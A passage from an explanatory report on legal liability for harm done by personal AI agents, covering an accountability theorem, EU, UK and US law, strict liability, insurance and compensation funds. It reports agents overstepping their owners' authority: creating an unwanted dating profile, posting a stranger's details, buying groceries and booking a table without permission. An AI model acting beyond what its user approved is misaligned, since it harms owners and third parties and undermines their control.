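*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) goes further and sets out a theorem that in some systems responsibility cannot be assigned acceptably. Its model covers groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. The theorem applies only if the group contains a loop, in which a person influences an agent whose output influences that person. Someone chatting with a personal AI assistant forms a loop of two.

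The model measures an agent's independence with three quantities:

- Executive autonomy, X, is the probability that the agent takes an action outside the set that its human would approve.
- Epistemic autonomy, E, is the share of the information in the agent's beliefs that its human lacks.
- Compound autonomy is X × E. The lowest value among the AI agents in such loops is called Λ.

An acceptable division of responsibility has to meet four conditions for every type of outcome:

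1. Attributability: only those whose actions affect the outcome bear responsibility for it.
2. Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome when they acted.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches a set minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem also has three technical premises. The first is that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its human would want and a policy of its own. The second is that whoever affects an outcome, and nobody else, can foresee it to some degree. The third is that the influences around the loop settle into a single stable state.

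From these premises, Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that no member of a loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability condition, nobody's share can exceed that figure either. Only the n members of the loop affect these outcomes, so their shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for one owner and one agent. If Λ were 0.6, each could bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility, and nobody would bear the remaining 0.2. More audits would help only if they made the agent less autonomous.

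Few personal agents seem likely to cross this threshold. Because Λ is a product, X alone must be above 0.5, meaning the owner would not approve more than half of the agent's actions. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, which gives a rough X of 0.39. No value of E could then raise Λ to 0.5. Nobody has measured these quantities in real agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 artificial groups, and accept that this shows only that the model is internally consistent.

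Several of the theorem's premises also fit personal agents poorly. Luo gave one instruction and heard nothing until the profile existed, so there was no loop while the agent was making it. The theorem's critical outcomes are ones that nobody outside the loop affects, but the makers of the harness and the dating site could easily have changed what happened to Luo. They could bear the share of responsibility that the theorem leaves unassigned.

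The supposed limit on owners' foresight is also doubtful. If an agent has overspent on 99 of the last 100 days, its owner can foresee that it will do so again, even if they know little about its reasoning. And the law often makes people pay for harm they had no particular reason to expect, as it does with dog owners in many countries.

Even below the threshold, a division of responsibility can count as acceptable under the theorem when software bears part of it. At Λ = 0.5, the owner's share of a joint outcome can't exceed half, so the other half falls to an agent that can't pay or apologise. The result is best read as a warning against limiting each person's responsibility to what they could foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest holding groups responsible instead, and point to the legal rule that each of several wrongdoers can owe the full amount.

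### Where private operators fall outside the rules

The EU's AI Act exempts most home operators from a deployer's duties. It also leaves out most AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exceptions are systems that are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under the Act's transparency rules. Suppliers of open-weight models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Even where the Act applies, it provides for orders and fines but not compensation.

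The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. A court may presume the defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

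The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. No court has decided whether corporate donations and company-paid maintainers would make OpenClaw commercial. A company that built OpenClaw into a product it sold would be liable for defects in the whole product. A private operator is not normally a manufacturer, so people who are harmed usually cannot bring a claim against one under the Directive.

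It also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. A family's deleted photographs might qualify. The appearance of the father's address in the group chat would not, and neither would Chong's distress unless it amounted to a medical condition.

Data protection law fits these cases better. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that publishing people's details on the open internet falls outside such an exemption. An operator whose agent publicly posts a stranger's photographs could therefore have legal duties. Whether this would help somebody in Malaysia depends on where the operator and the website are.

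Britain has a similar household exemption. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they develop or use handle personal data. That statement does not cover private operators, whose position depends on the exemption. Under Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, also from January 2026, organisations should limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. A person running an agent at home has no organisation to take these steps.

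The United States relies mainly on state law about negligence and defective products. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that American courts usually treat standalone software as a service, so the rules for defective products don't apply to it. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, writes that a California statute prevents companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. The statute's wording covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it should apply to private operators too. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

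Members of Congress have proposed several changes:

- The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims against AI companies, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.
- The AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Certification would create a presumption that an agent complies with the Act. The law firm DWT (2026) points out that questions remain about who is liable when an agent follows an ambiguous instruction or exceeds its authority.
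- The AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, reports Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.
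- The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Most of these proposals concern companies. The AI Agent Accountability Act's rule for operators covers only hacking, and it would not apply to someone who had no idea what their agent was doing. On 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

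Private operators therefore escape most rules written for AI, but general laws still apply to them. In most countries, people can sue anyone whose carelessness injures them, whether or not that person used an agent.

### Fault or strict liability

Under a fault rule, the injured person must show that the operator was careless. Courts have no settled standard for a careful operator of a home agent, and some harm happens without much carelessness. Haykel cites Operator, an early OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. The journalist had logged it into a grocery account that held his payment details. But OpenAI had built safeguards to stop this kind of purchase, and he could reasonably have relied on them.

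Strict liability would make operators pay for harm their agents cause even if they had been careful. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a version that researchers at Harvard have proposed, based on medieval English law about animals. They would classify AI by how dangerous it is and whether anybody can answer for it. A harmless chatbot with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian. A system that controls a vehicle is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. An open-source model that thousands of people copy and alter is like a fox, which society mostly tolerates. A dangerous system outside anyone's control is like a wolf.

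The comparison with animals helps to separate a home agent from its model. The model may be like a wild animal that nobody owns, but an agent on somebody's laptop has an owner. The same agent can also become more dangerous when its owner connects it to a bank account. It would make sense for strict liability to depend on such permissions, so that somebody whose agent can only read recipes isn't treated like somebody whose agent can move money.

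Others would reserve strict liability for the gravest harm. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended holding developers and deployers strictly liable when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Ohm also suggested letting people sue over losses from an agent's cyberattack.

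### Why tracing matters more than the choice of rule

Suppose an operator could prevent a $10,000 harm by spending $2,000 on precautions, which would leave society $8,000 better off. If the operator didn't take them and the harm occurred, a court would probably find the operator careless, so the operator would owe $10,000 under either a fault rule or strict liability.

But suppose injured people trace only 5 per cent of such operators. The expected liability is then 0.05 × $10,000 = $500. An operator who cares only about money skips the precaution and saves an expected $1,500.

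Tracing more than 20 per cent of operators would change the decision, because the expected liability would then exceed $2,000. Damages above $40,000 would also change it, even if only 5 per cent of operators were traced. At that tracing rate, damages would have to be 20 times the harm, or $200,000, for the expected liability to equal the full harm.

Higher damages don't deter people who can't pay them. An operator with $15,000 to lose faces an expected loss of at most $750 if the chance of being traced is 5 per cent. Someone with only $1,500 to lose would not spend $2,000 to avoid liability, even if they were certain to be traced. Large awards would also fall on the wrong people, since the operators who are easiest to trace are those who did nothing to hide.

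The table applies five remedies to this example, with tracing still at 5 per cent.

| Remedy | What the injured person has to do | What skipping the precaution costs the operator, on average | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Trace the operator and prove carelessness | $500, or less if proof often fails | No settled standard of care |
| Strict liability of operators | Trace the operator and prove that the agent caused the harm | $500 | Careful operators also pay |
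| Shared liability | Trace any one of the parties responsible | $500, unless another party passes on its costs | The party that is easiest to find may pay for everyone |
| Compulsory insurance | Trace the operator or the policy | Up to $500 in higher premiums | The most careless operators may not insure |
| Compensation fund | Prove that an agent caused the harm | Nothing, if everyone pays the same levy | Nobody has to explain what happened |

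### Shared liability, insurance and a fund

Shared liability helps when the operator is missing or poor. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full $10,000 from any one of the responsible parties, which can then seek contributions from the others. A company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm. Nectar AI, for instance, could have prevented Luo's unwanted profile by sending him a confirmation message.

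The rule would be much harsher on people who write free software. A volunteer who contributed one feature to OpenClaw could owe a stranger $10,000 for a harm in which the feature played a small part, and many volunteers would stop contributing. Shared liability seems fairer if it covers only parties that earn money from the activity and could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. But the injured person could then sue only the operator when a private operator runs a fork with an open-weight model and uses no negligent service.

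Compulsory insurance compensates victims when operators can't pay, as it does with drivers, but it doesn't solve the problem of tracing operators. In the example, the $2,000 precaution saves the insurer only $500 on average, so the insurer won't offer a discount big enough to cover the cost. An authority would also struggle to check whether the operators of a million home computers were insured. Services could instead ask agents for proof of insurance, which would also make their operators easier to trace.

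Insurers would need to know how often agents cause harm, and there is still little data. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents since July 2025, 42 of them disclosed in the last four months. The median incident took 70 days to become known. An insurer could start with a low limit on payouts and require safe settings, but its first prices would be largely guesswork.

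A compensation fund could pay victims when no operator or insurer does. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers finance, does this for victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. If one agent in a thousand caused $10,000 of harm each year, a fund would need $10 a year per agent, plus its running costs. It could collect this most easily from model companies and large services. Operators of fully local agents might then pay nothing, although people harmed by those agents would still need compensation.

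A flat levy gives nobody a reason to be careful. The fund could instead charge a company more if agents using its products caused more harm. If a better default halved the harm from a company's million agents, the company would save $5 million a year in levies, far more than most defaults cost to write. This would work poorly for anonymous agents, because the fund would often not know whose product they used.

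Haykel also discusses giving companies immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and greater openness. Nobody could audit every home operator, but a law could cap the liability of those who keep a certified set-up and preserve their logs. That would protect beginners from bearing the blame for failures they had little control over. The cap would leave some injured people without full compensation, so it would make more sense alongside a fund that pays the rest.

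### Repairs other than money

Many harms from personal agents are too small for a lawsuit or have little to do with money. Vogel recounts that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. A lawyer would cost more than that, so he would need a cheap forum for his claim.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes mostly online, is a possible model for handling complaints about home agents. In February 2024 it ruled in favour of Jake Moffatt after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. Haykel recounts that the tribunal found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether or not it came from a chatbot. A similar tribunal could hear complaints about home agents, but only after somebody had found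 the operator.

Removing the profile quickly mattered more to Chong than deciding who was to blame. A website can remove a profile without identifying anyone, so requiring websites to respond to complaints about fake profiles within a few days would help even when every other remedy fails. People whose genuine profiles attract false complaints would need a way to appeal.

Injured people also need an explanation of what happened, and a fund could pay them without anyone providing one. The fund could partly fix this by taking over their claims after paying, as insurers commonly do, and then looking for the operator. Unlike one injured person, it can afford investigators and combine many complaints about the same agent. If this raised the chance of tracing the operator from 5 to 25 per cent in the earlier example, the operator's expected liability would rise to $2,500. The $2,000 precaution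 would then be worth taking, at least for operators with enough money to pay damages.
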